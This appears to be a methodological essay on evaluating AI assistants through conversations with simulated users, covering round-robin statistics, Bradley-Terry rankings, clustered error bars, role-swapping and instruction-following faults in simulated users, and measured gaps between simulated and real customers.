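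In self-chat, *i* and *j* are the same model, so its model effect and partner effect always appear as a sum. Leaving interaction aside, a model that is 10 points better than average as a speaker and 10 points worse as a partner gets the same score as an average one. Running more self-chats would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate the two effects.

A round robin contains enough information to separate model effects from partner effects, but simple averages don't separate them. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, have model effects of +2, 0 and −2. X is also an excellent partner, perhaps because it asks good questions, so its partner effect is +12, while Y and Z each have a partner effect of −6. The overall average is 60, and we assume no interaction or error to keep the arithmetic simple.

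| Tested model | With X | With Y | With Z | Average without self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (74) | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Y | 72 | (54) | 54 | 63 |
| Z | 70 | 52 | (52) | 61 |

The self-chat scores, in brackets, put X 20 points ahead of Y, although X is only 2 points better as a speaker. The round-robin averages put X last because it is the only model that never has X as a partner. If all three models had talked to the same outside panel, the scores would have shown the 2-point gaps correctly.

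Loncke and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this. For three models, it multiplies a model's own average by 4, adds twice the others' average when they talked to it, subtracts 6 times the overall average, and divides by 3. The others averaged 71 when they talked to X, so its model effect is (4 × 56 + 2 × 71 − 6 × 60) ÷ 3 = 2, the correct value. The problem shrinks with more models. With 11, the lack of itself as a partner would lower X's average by only 1.2 points instead of 6.

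The formula doesn't separate the interaction from random error. Loncke and colleagues explain that this requires at least two measurements of each pair, which are difficult to get from families but easy to get from language models, since they can play the same scenario again. *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) shows that the social relations model is closely related to mixed-effects models, which ordinary statistics software can fit.

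With one fixed simulated user, the partner effect is the same for every tested model, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's. The interaction between model and user does not cancel, so if A beats B, A may be the better model in general or may just suit that user. Using a panel averages the interactions over many partners and lets the evaluator measure how large they are.

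### When the best model depends on the partner

Suppose an evaluator tests two assistants with a patient simulated user and with a terse one.

| | Patient user | Terse user | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 55 | 67.5 |
| Assistant B | 75 | 65 | 70 |

If *p* is the share of patient users, A's average is 55 + 25*p* and B's is 65 + 10*p*. A is ahead when 15*p* is more than 10, which means more than two thirds of users are patient. An evaluator who used only the patient user would recommend A, and running thousands more conversations with that user would just make the recommendation look more certain.

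The interaction causes the reversal, since without it the gap between A and B would be the same with every partner. B's model effect puts it only 1.25 points above the average of 68.75, while each interaction moves a score 3.75 points up or down. An evaluator who reported only the score for the even mix would rank B first, which is correct for that mix but hides that a company with mostly patient customers should choose A. Reporting the score with each kind of user is more useful, since the company may know what share of its customers are patient.

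Something similar may have happened in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on SOTOPIA's 450 tasks with different partners. A judge model scored goal completion out of 10.

| Version of the tested model | Partner: original Qwen | Partner: Llama 3.1 | Self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
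| Original | 4.33 | 4.99 | 4.58 |
| Told to be concise | 4.69 | 4.68 | 4.77 |
| Standard training | 4.96 | 5.55 | 5.25 |
| Gong and colleagues' training | 5.61 | 5.81 | 6.03 |

Their own training method ranked first with every partner, which is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on a particular partner. Lower in the ranking, telling the model to be concise helped when its partner was Qwen and hurt when its partner was Llama. This difference could be partly chance, because the original model paired with the original Qwen is apparently the same pairing as the original model in self-chat, yet the two scores differ by 0.25.

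*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a much larger reversal in a card game. One training method ranked first against outside opponents, which included other language models and simple programs. But when the 20 trained agents played each other, the agents trained with that method finished 17.7th on average. This result may not carry over to conversation, because direct opponents probably produce stronger interactions than a customer and an assistant do.

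Smaller partner effects are common in conversation too. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports that larger partners raised the two speakers' combined score in SOTOPIA but didn't consistently help the smallest tested model. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points when they changed only the model simulating the user.

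### From judgements to a ranking

When raters or a judge model compare models in pairs, the simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. If A wins 14 of 20 comparisons with B, its win rate is 70 per cent. This could still be luck. The binomial test asks how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. For 14 of 20, counting lopsided results in either direction, the answer is 11.5 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5 per cent before they rule out chance. For 70 of 100, which is the same win rate, it is less than one in 10,000. (Many evaluators leave ties out of this test. They should then say how many there were, since 14 wins, 6 losses and 80 ties would mean that the models are hard to tell apart.)

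An error bar is often more informative than a test. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a win rate *w* from *n* comparisons is √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula works badly for small samples. If A wins all 20 comparisons, it gives an error of zero, as if A could never lose. Even with 100 observations, their simulated 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which common software includes. For 20 wins out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. For 14 out of 20, it runs from 48 to 85 per cent, which includes 50 per cent, an even contest.

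Win rates can mislead when models have faced different opponents. Suppose P wins 30 of 50 comparisons with Q, Q wins 80 of 100 with R, and P and R never meet. Q has won 100 of its 150 comparisons, or 67 per cent, and P has won 60 per cent. Q ranks first by win rate, although it lost most of its comparisons with P, because only Q faced R, a weak opponent.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with this by giving each competitor a strength. The chance that one competitor beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two:

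chance that *i* beats *j* = strengthᵢ ÷ (strengthᵢ + strengthⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set R's strength to 1. Q beat R 80 per cent of the time, and 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so Q's strength is 4. P beat Q 60 per cent of the time, and 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6, so P's strength is 6. The ranking is now P, Q, R. The model also predicts that P would beat R in 6 ÷ (6 + 1), or about 86 per cent, of comparisons, even though the two have never been compared directly.

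In this example the strengths match the results exactly because only two pairs have met. When all three pairs have met, usually no set of strengths matches every result. A program then finds the strengths that make each competitor's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A tournament in which newcomers meet only some of the others needs a calculation like this, because otherwise a newcomer could rank first just by facing weak opponents.

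The prediction about P and R assumes that the result depends only on the two models' strengths. If P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each 60 per cent of the time over the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength, and the ranking doesn't show the cycle. The Bradley-Terry model also has no term for a third party, such as a simulated user. If raters compared transcripts in which P and Q each talked to a patient simulated user, the strengths apply to patient users, and the order could change with terse ones.

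### Conversations from the same scenario

The binomial test assumes that comparisons are independent, like coin tosses. This is rarely true of role-play, because evaluators usually run each scenario several times. Suppose A and B play ten scenarios ten times each, and A wins 70 of the 100 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, this would be overwhelming evidence of a difference between A and B. But suppose A won all ten comparisons in seven of the scenarios and lost all ten in the other three, perhaps because A always asks tenants about their children and never about their pets. The repeats then add no information, and A has effectively won 7 comparisons out of 10. Ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 34 per cent of the time.

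Results are seldom this extreme, so the evaluator needs a way to measure how alike the conversations in each scenario are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which come from this formula:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (sₖ − s̄)(sₗ − s̄)

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of conversations, s̄ is the average score, and sₖ and sₗ are the scores of two different conversations from the same scenario. Σ sums the product over all such pairs, counting each pair once in each order. If conversations from one scenario tend to score on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For the ten scenarios above, the standard error rises from 4.6 to 14.5 percentage points. On a real reading test with several questions about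 each passage, Miller found a clustered error just over three times the ordinary one.

Conversations can share a partner, a time of day or a software version, among other things, so an evaluator has to decide what to cluster by. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the answer depends on how the researcher sampled the data or assigned the treatments. In most role-play tests, the evaluator picks a few scenarios to represent all the situations users might bring and runs each one several times, so the scenario is the unit to cluster by.

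Gong and colleagues did this for SOTOPIA, where every scenario has five pairs of characters. Over all 90 scenarios, their method beat the next best by 0.34 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.65. On the 14 hardest scenarios, it beat the original model by 0.91 points, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 1.94. The larger lead is less certain because it comes from only 14 scenarios, even though these produced 70 conversations.

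New scenarios are usually worth more than repeats. Repeating a scenario averages out the randomness in how a conversation goes, but not the randomness in which scenarios the evaluator chose. In Miller's example, answers are scored right or wrong, and the questions range from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

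Giving both models the same scenarios also makes the comparison more precise. The evaluator can subtract B's score from A's within each scenario and calculate the error from those differences. A hard scenario lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with different scenarios for each model, with no extra conversations needed.

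Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. They suggest a Bayesian model that separately estimates how much scores vary between and within clusters. Ten scenarios are too few for the clustered formula, however many conversations each produces.

Some studies count each speaker's score as a separate result. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), two copies of a model held 120 conversations, which gave 240 results. The two scores from one conversation are linked, since a failed deal can lower both, so the 240 results carry less information than 240 separate conversations would.

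Treating each message as a separate data point is riskier still. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for links between 66 measures of individual turns and labels for manipulative behaviour in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Of the 65 links that looked significant when every turn counted separately, 30 were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for similarity between turns from the same conversation. All the conversations came from four people, one of whom supplied 79 per cent of the data, and the same correction changed almost nothing on three public collections. The size of the problem therefore varies a lot between datasets, and an evaluator can't know it without checking.

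In a round robin, results that share a competitor are also linked. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and had every agent negotiate with every other. Because one stubborn agent affects the results of every agent it meets, they clustered the errors by both pair and negotiator when analysing the roughly 120,000 negotiations.

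They also worked out how many negotiations they needed to pick a winner reliably. They drew random samples of various sizes from the results of a practice round and simulated 1,000 competitions with each size. With about 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same prompt typically won at least 95 per cent of the time. The winner would therefore probably win again against the same opponents, but a different set of opponents could change the result.

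The same limit applies to a test with one simulated user. An evaluator who used 24 partners can cluster by partner to see how much the ranking depends on them. That check is impossible with one partner, so even a very narrow error bar doesn't account for the possibility that another user would have reversed the result.

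## Running the conversation: keeping to the role and knowing when to stop

After the evaluator writes the scenarios and pairs the models, a program runs the conversations, usually with nobody watching. The model playing the user can drop its role halfway through, and the tested model will still get a score for that conversation.

### The loop

Either side can speak first. In *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) have the assistant open with a greeting, and the simulated customer replies with its problem. In *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), an early system where one model plays a user and directs another through a task, the simulated user opens with an instruction. The opening can also come from a real person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a simulated user whose first message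 comes from WildChat and whose later messages come from a model.

The program running the conversation keeps a separate copy of it for each model. A chat model's input is its system prompt followed by messages labelled "user" or "assistant", and the model always writes the next assistant message, so each model has to be the assistant in its own copy. Each copy starts with that model's own role prompt. Suppose Priya, the tenant with the broken boiler, writes "boiler's dead, can someone come tomorrow". The program labels this as an assistant message in Priya's copy and as a user message in the letting agent's copy. The agent's reply gets the opposite labels.

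Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, keep one neutral record of who said what and relabel it for each model just before that model writes. For Priya and the agent, the rule is:

Priya's copy: Priya → SELF, agent → PARTNER

agent's copy: agent → SELF, Priya → PARTNER

The words and their order stay the same. To test whether the relabelling mattered, Luo and Laban ran the same conversations with an ordinary running transcript as the history, using all nine pairings of three models, including GPT-4o mini with itself. Human annotators found that one speaker had slipped into the other's role in 9 to 82 per cent of the conversations that used the transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none that used the relabelled copies. A small bug in the code that prepares the history could therefore be mistaken for a weakness in a model.

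The program also needs a way to decide when to stop. The customer in *τ²-Bench* can end the conversation with one of three code words, which mean that it has reached its goal, the agent has transferred it to someone else, or the scenario doesn't give it enough information to continue. *CAMEL* has a code word for a finished task, and the program also stops if the simulated user gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant starts giving instructions, or after 40 messages. The message limit is meant to save money, because the cost of resending the history grows with the square of the conversation's length. Luo and Laban have another model read the latest messages and decide whether the conversation is ending, based on signs such as thanks or a goodbye. They also limit each speaker to 25 turns.

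### Why the roles slip

Developers train chat models to be helpful in messages labelled as the assistant's. A model playing Priya, the user, also writes under that label, and its only instruction to ask for help instead of offering it is in the role prompt.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this conflict inside a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and subtracted the assistant average from the user average to get a direction that corresponds to playing the user. They compared this direction with those for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most pointed the opposite way, especially "accommodating", "rational"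 and "cooperative", although the relationship was modest.

The user direction is more useful for explaining the problem than for fixing it. Adding it to the activations while the model wrote made the messages shorter and more casual, but adding it strongly exaggerated the simulated users' behaviour. Simulated mathematics students then expressed doubt in 57 per cent of their messages, compared with 34 per cent for real students and 39 per cent for the model without the added direction. Adding it strongly also weakened the traits that distinguish one simulated user from another.

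Jeong and colleagues also found that activation along the user direction weakened over conversations of 20 to 40 messages. One possible reason, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the role prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it has less and less influence on the next message. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Once Priya has offered to help the agent, her offer is part of the history, and both models treat it as an example of how she talks.

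### What goes wrong

Suppose the agent offers Wednesday at 4 pm and Priya replies, "I've booked that for you. Is there anything else I can help you with?" She has swapped roles with the agent. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) looked for such swaps in more than 2,500 conversations, mainly between customers and sellers of cars, hotel rooms or industrial supplies. The rate ranged from 5 to 70 per cent depending on the model. Customers swapped roles more often than sellers, and the first swap came at turn 7.6 on average. Reasoning before each reply lowered the rate only slightly, from 37.7 to 32.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed above 60 per cent even when its prompt said that it represented only the customer's interests.

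Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for role swaps only in the conversations that ended in a deal, which were about 93 per cent of the total. A test that checked only whether the customer had booked a room would therefore have missed every swap they found. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 had the lowest average swap rate, so current models may swap roles less often.

Priya could instead stay in role but reveal her private goal ("I'd like £60 off, but I'd take £30"), or mention the toddler and the fault code before the agent asks.

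She could also invent a fact, such as her tenancy number. Barres and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play both sides of 200 conversations, then had two people read each one and note every mistake by the simulated customer.

| Setting | Conversations | Customer made a mistake | Mistake ruled out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Online shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecoms | 50 | 16% | 6% |

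Invented or misstated details accounted for 15 of the 47 airline mistakes. Barres and colleagues credit the lower telecoms rate to the customer's simulated phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can check the phone instead of making up an answer.

A simulated user can do more damage by leaving something out than by making something up. If Priya accepts the appointment and forgets to ask for a discount, the agent never gets to negotiate one. Missing instructions caused most of the airline mistakes that made success impossible.

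Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, tested this with much longer instructions. Their simulated user had to make a series of bookings, trying the options in a fixed order, such as asking for five models of taxi in turn until one was available. The program set in advance which requests would fail, so nearly every departure from the instructions came from the simulated user. The same model, Qwen3 235B, followed the instructions correctly in 62.8 per cent of 500 tasks when the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8 per cent when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, which gave the simulated user a record of what it had already tried.

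A tested model that happens to repeat details gets a more competent simulated user than a terse one does, and it may score higher for that reason alone. This is a problem for comparisons between models, because even a single simulated user may affect their scores differently.

Models can also repeat themselves. After the agent has offered Wednesday, Priya might still ask whether an engineer can come before Thursday. *CAMEL* reports that some assistants merely repeated the user's instruction. The most familiar repetition comes at the end, when the agent says "You're welcome, have a good evening", Priya says "Thanks, you too", and neither stops. In *MARG* (2024), a system in which several models review a scientific paper together, the leader thanked the others for their feedback, they told the leader it was welcome, and the leader thanked them again. The program now looks for exact duplicates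 and tells the model not to send the message again.

Ending too early is worse for the score. Priya might write "Yes, please book Wednesday at 4" and add the stop signal to the same message. The conversation ends before the agent can make the booking, so the agent scores zero under a rule that checks the appointments book. All eight telecoms mistakes in *τ²-Bench* were early endings.

Simulated users can have lower fault rates than this. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that sometimes have to consult a user while working with apps, a manual check found that 4 of 312 replies from the simulated user were incorrect, or 1.3 per cent. This rate is per reply, whereas the *τ²-Bench* figures are per conversation. If mistakes are independent, a simulated user with this error rate will make at least one mistake in about 12 per cent of ten-reply conversations.

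### Do the replies get worse over time?

A model can stay in its role and still become tedious or lose the thread. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) studied this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*. They used a negotiation exercise from a communication-training company, in which a trainee chooses what to say from a menu and a character gives scripted answers. The researchers followed the recommended route through 23 exchanges and had a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained on 90 scenarios write an alternative to each of the character's answers.

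Thirty-eight raters each went through about half of the exchanges. At every turn, they saw the human-written and model-written answers in random order and chose the one that fitted the conversation better. Afterwards they scored both answers on six qualities.

Scores for the human-written answers rose over the conversation, while those for the model's answers fell. For overall quality, marked out of 5, the difference shifted by 0.029 points per turn in favour of the human writers, or about 0.6 points from the first exchange to the last. Naturalness and fit with the context, both marked out of 3, each shifted by about 0.02 per turn. The model was better at using facts from the scenario early on, but this advantage shrank as well. (A judge model found a similar but only borderline pattern in three more scenarios.)

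When the raters chose directly between answers, they preferred the human writing overall. Fewer than half chose the model's answer in 20 of the 23 exchanges. But that share varied widely, from 5 per cent at turn 12 to 68 per cent at turn 19, and had no significant downward trend, so the evidence that the model got worse comes from the scores.

The model also never took part in a real conversation, because the trainee's lines were fixed. The prompt included the trainee's next line, so the model had to write something that led up to it. If it took the negotiation in a new direction, the trainee would carry on as though the character had given the scripted answer. Some of the decline could come from this mismatch. But the fixed lines also kept the conversation on course, and two models talking freely could drift much further. The study gives a reason to check late turns separately, but its rate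 of decline may not apply to role-play between two models, especially with models newer than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

### UserProxyBench

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how well simulated users follow their instructions. It used 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecoms, an airline, an online shop and a bank. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and each of seven models played the customer once per task. This produced 2,625 conversations, of which 2,618 could be scored.

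For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the customer waited for the agent to ask for a phone number. Each criterion had to quote the instruction it came from and concern only the customer. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria, and then Opus applied them without knowing which model had played the customer. The customer's score did not depend on whether the agent succeeded.

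A conversation counts as faithful only if the customer meets every criterion that applies:

fidelity score = conversations with no failed criterion ÷ all scored conversations

This standard is strict. If the six criteria were independent, a customer with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each one would meet them all, and so count as faithful, in only 74 per cent of conversations.

| Model playing the customer | Fidelity score | GPT-5.5's task score | Cost per conversation |
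|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 72.0% | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 61.2% | 77.9% | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.9% | 64.4% | $0.014 |

The same agent's score varied by 15.2 points depending on which model played the customer. The agent could score well even when the customer broke its instructions. Qwen ranked sixth for fidelity to its instructions, but the agent got its third-best score with Qwen as the customer. Overall, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4 per cent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

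The most common failure was giving information too early, with 480 cases. One customer introduced itself as John Smith and gave its phone number before the agent had asked for either. Giving information early lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 percentage points on average, and in the median comparison the rate was 3.3 points higher. Departing from the goal, for instance by stopping early or accepting something the instructions ruled out, happened in only 134 cases but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

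The task score therefore reflects the rare failures that ruin the task but mostly misses a common one, in which the customer gives too much away and makes the task easier. In successful conversations with such a customer, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions, so it got the same score for doing less of what the test was supposed to measure. This is a bigger problem for anyone using the test to compare conversational skill than for someone who only wants to know whether refunds go through.

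The single fidelity score also hides differences between customers. Without the criteria about early disclosure, Qwen rises from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B falls from fourth to last. In one telecoms conversation, Gemma 26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still succeeded.

The scoring misses some failures too. In 54 telecoms conversations, the customer never took an action that the correct solution required, but 23 of them passed every criterion. The same model wrote and applied the criteria, and only one person audited a sample of the results.

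Jain and Sandhu say that their fidelity score measures whether the simulated customer follows its brief, so a customer can score highly without behaving like a person. Many real customers give their name and phone number in the first message. A simulated customer that does this may be realistic, but it breaks the benchmark's rules, and one that waits to be asked for each detail may get full marks despite being unrealistic. Realistic simulated customers can also be bad at following instructions. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the customer was responsible for 75 per cent of failures when UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, played the part, compared with 21 per cent when real people did.

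### Preventing and handling faults

The best time to catch a fault is before it reaches the tested model. A second model can check each of the simulated user's drafts against the role prompt and trigger a new draft if something is wrong. According to Teja and colleagues, DuetSim, a 2024 system, uses a second model this way to catch mistakes and made-up information.

The simulated user can also keep its own notes. Teja and colleagues had it record its goal, what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next before each message. With an assistant that replied only "success" or "failure", this raised the share of tasks in which Qwen3 235B, playing the user, followed its instructions from 72.6 to 93.2 per cent. Repeating the full instructions at every turn lowered the share to 64.2 per cent. When the notes listed the options tried but not whether the last one had worked, it fell to 35 per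 cent, because the user often booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other options. A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, did worse with the full notes than without them.

To reduce role swaps, Shekkizhar and colleagues required each model to state its role in a separate field before every message. This cut the rate of swaps to about 9 per cent in the GPT and Claude models they tested. Reminding the models of their roles every few turns made the conversations disorderly.

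The evaluator can discard any faulty conversation that gets through, but this can bias the comparison. Suppose two assistants are equally good, and both succeed in 90 per cent of easy scenarios and 50 per cent of hard ones when the user makes no mistakes. With 50 conversations of each kind, both should score 70 per cent. Assistant A repeats details, so the user makes mistakes in only 10 per cent of conversations of both kinds. Assistant B is terse, and the user makes mistakes in 10 per cent of its easy conversations and 60 per cent of its hard ones. Discarding the faulty conversations leaves A with 45 easy and 45 hard ones, and it still scores 70 per cent. B is left with 45 easy ones but only 20 hard ones, so it scores 78 per cent.

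The evaluator could fix this example by repeating each scenario until a conversation is clean, or by averaging the easy and hard scores separately and giving the two averages equal weight. Neither fix works if the simulated user's mistakes depend on how the conversation is going. If the user tends to make mistakes when the agent is confusing, the clean conversations will mostly be the ones in which the agent was clear.

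Checking only the failed conversations causes another bias. In *ARGUS*, up to 64.7 per cent of conversations with a faulty simulated user still counted as successes, depending on the model and method behind the user. An evaluator who removes failures caused by the user but keeps successes that the user made too easy will raise every score. *CUEing User Simulators* reports an adjusted success rate that leaves out failures caused by the user or the software. With real people as the customers, the adjustment raised the agent's rate from 61 to 75 per cent. Real customers cause some failures too, so the adjusted rate does not measure how often the agent would succeed in practice.

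Evaluators should publish scores with and without the faulty conversations, along with each tested model's fault rate. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, counts for each model how many conversations ended early or reached the 100-turn limit. It also breaks down the error rate by the patient's personality, education, health literacy and memory of their medical history. If most of the discarded conversations involved patients who struggled to understand, the score for the remaining conversations would apply mainly to patients who didn't.

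## How simulated users differ from real ones

A simulated user can follow its role prompt and still behave unlike a real person. A model playing Priya, a tenant and tired nurse whose boiler has been broken for two days, might write "It would be wonderful if someone could look at my boiler, thank you so much!" The role prompt allows this, but few people in her situation would write it. Several studies have measured such differences, which lower a test's content validity.

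### The same tasks with people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play τ-bench customers and gave each one a written description of the person to play. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations with the agent, GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The human took eight turns to finish and GPT-4o took three.

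Zhou and colleagues used word lists and search patterns to count such differences, which they grouped into four dimensions. Communication style includes the length and politeness of messages. Information pattern is how much the customer reveals and how early. Clarification covers questions and signs of doubt or certainty. Error reaction covers emotion, accusations and changes of plan. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-4o, with a score for how closely each matches the rate for people.

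| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| change plan or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The score is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

*M* is the model's value, *H* is the value for people, and min is the smaller of the two. A perfect match scores 100. For politeness, the smaller value is 15.3 and the sum is 64.3, so the score is 100 × (2 × 15.3) ÷ 64.3, or 47.6.

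The score depends only on the ratio between the two values, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, used expressions of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 1.0 per cent for people. It scored 17 on this behaviour, although the difference was less than ten percentage points. The score also compares averages, so if half of real customers were always polite and the other half never were, a simulated customer who was polite in every second message would score 100.

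An overall index averages six numbers, four of which are the scores for the dimensions above. The fifth reflects how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth reflects how closely a model's answers to a satisfaction survey match people's. Among the models, DeepSeek V3.1 scored highest on the index, at 76.0. The groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

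| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 59.2 |

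Style is where the models did worst. Even the best of the 31 on this dimension, Qwen3 235B, scored only 60.8.

The error reaction column is the least reliable, because the program counted words like "useless" or "instead" anywhere in the conversation, even when the agent hadn't just made a mistake. Individual conversations do show a difference between real and simulated users, though. In one airline task, the agent found a booking that wasn't the customer's trip from New York to Chicago. The human user replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong trip.

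The gap between simulated and real users may be wider than these figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role well and answered the survey thoughtfully. A researcher who checked 51 conversations by hand would have kept 40, but GPT-5 had rejected six of those. Real customers aren't screened, so they are probably messier than these participants.

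### Success rates and satisfaction

GPT-5.2 solved 63.6 per cent of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, solving up to 77.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", since the agent has less to do when the customer volunteers every detail and never loses patience.

Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate users or fictional characters, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. A success rate close to the human one is therefore weak evidence of a good simulated user, because a simulated customer who is too helpful but forgets part of the task could produce that rate by accident.

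The models' survey ratings were also too generous. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, its answers on whether the agent seemed human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes") averaged 1.11 steps higher than theirs, out of a possible two. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found that simulated users were similarly generous when rating their own conversations. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users, all about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. Simulated users gave the assistant an average of 1.997 out of 2 for detail, while human readers of the same conversations gave it 1.873. People who rated their own conversations with an assistant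 gave it 1.651.

The simulated users' messages were just as positive. They praised the assistant in 99.6 per cent of conversations and promised to follow its advice in 95.6 per cent. Among real users, 25.1 per cent gave only positive feedback, 71.7 per cent gave none, and 13.6 per cent made a promise. The real users talked to assistants from several companies and the simulated users only to GPT models, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. Differences between the assistants could explain some of the gap in satisfaction, but they are unlikely to explain why nearly every simulated user promised to follow the assistant's advice.

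People's judgements also disagreed with τ-bench's fixed rule, which compares the final database with the correct one. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those that scored 1. Customers can't see the shop's database, so they may not know that the agent returned the wrong item. The rule can also fail an agent because the participant misread the instructions.

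### Why one conversation at a time is not enough

A rater who reads simulated conversations one by one can miss differences that show up only in counts. Suppose 100 simulated tenants all thank the agent in their first message, but only 15 of 100 real tenants do. The rater might pass every simulated conversation, because each is believable on its own.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) defines a distribution P for real users' behaviour and a distribution Q for simulated users' behaviour, and aims to measure the gap between them. Nobody can observe either distribution directly, so the evaluator takes a collection of real conversations, has a model extract each user's goal, and gives that goal to a simulated user. This produces a second collection to compare with the first.

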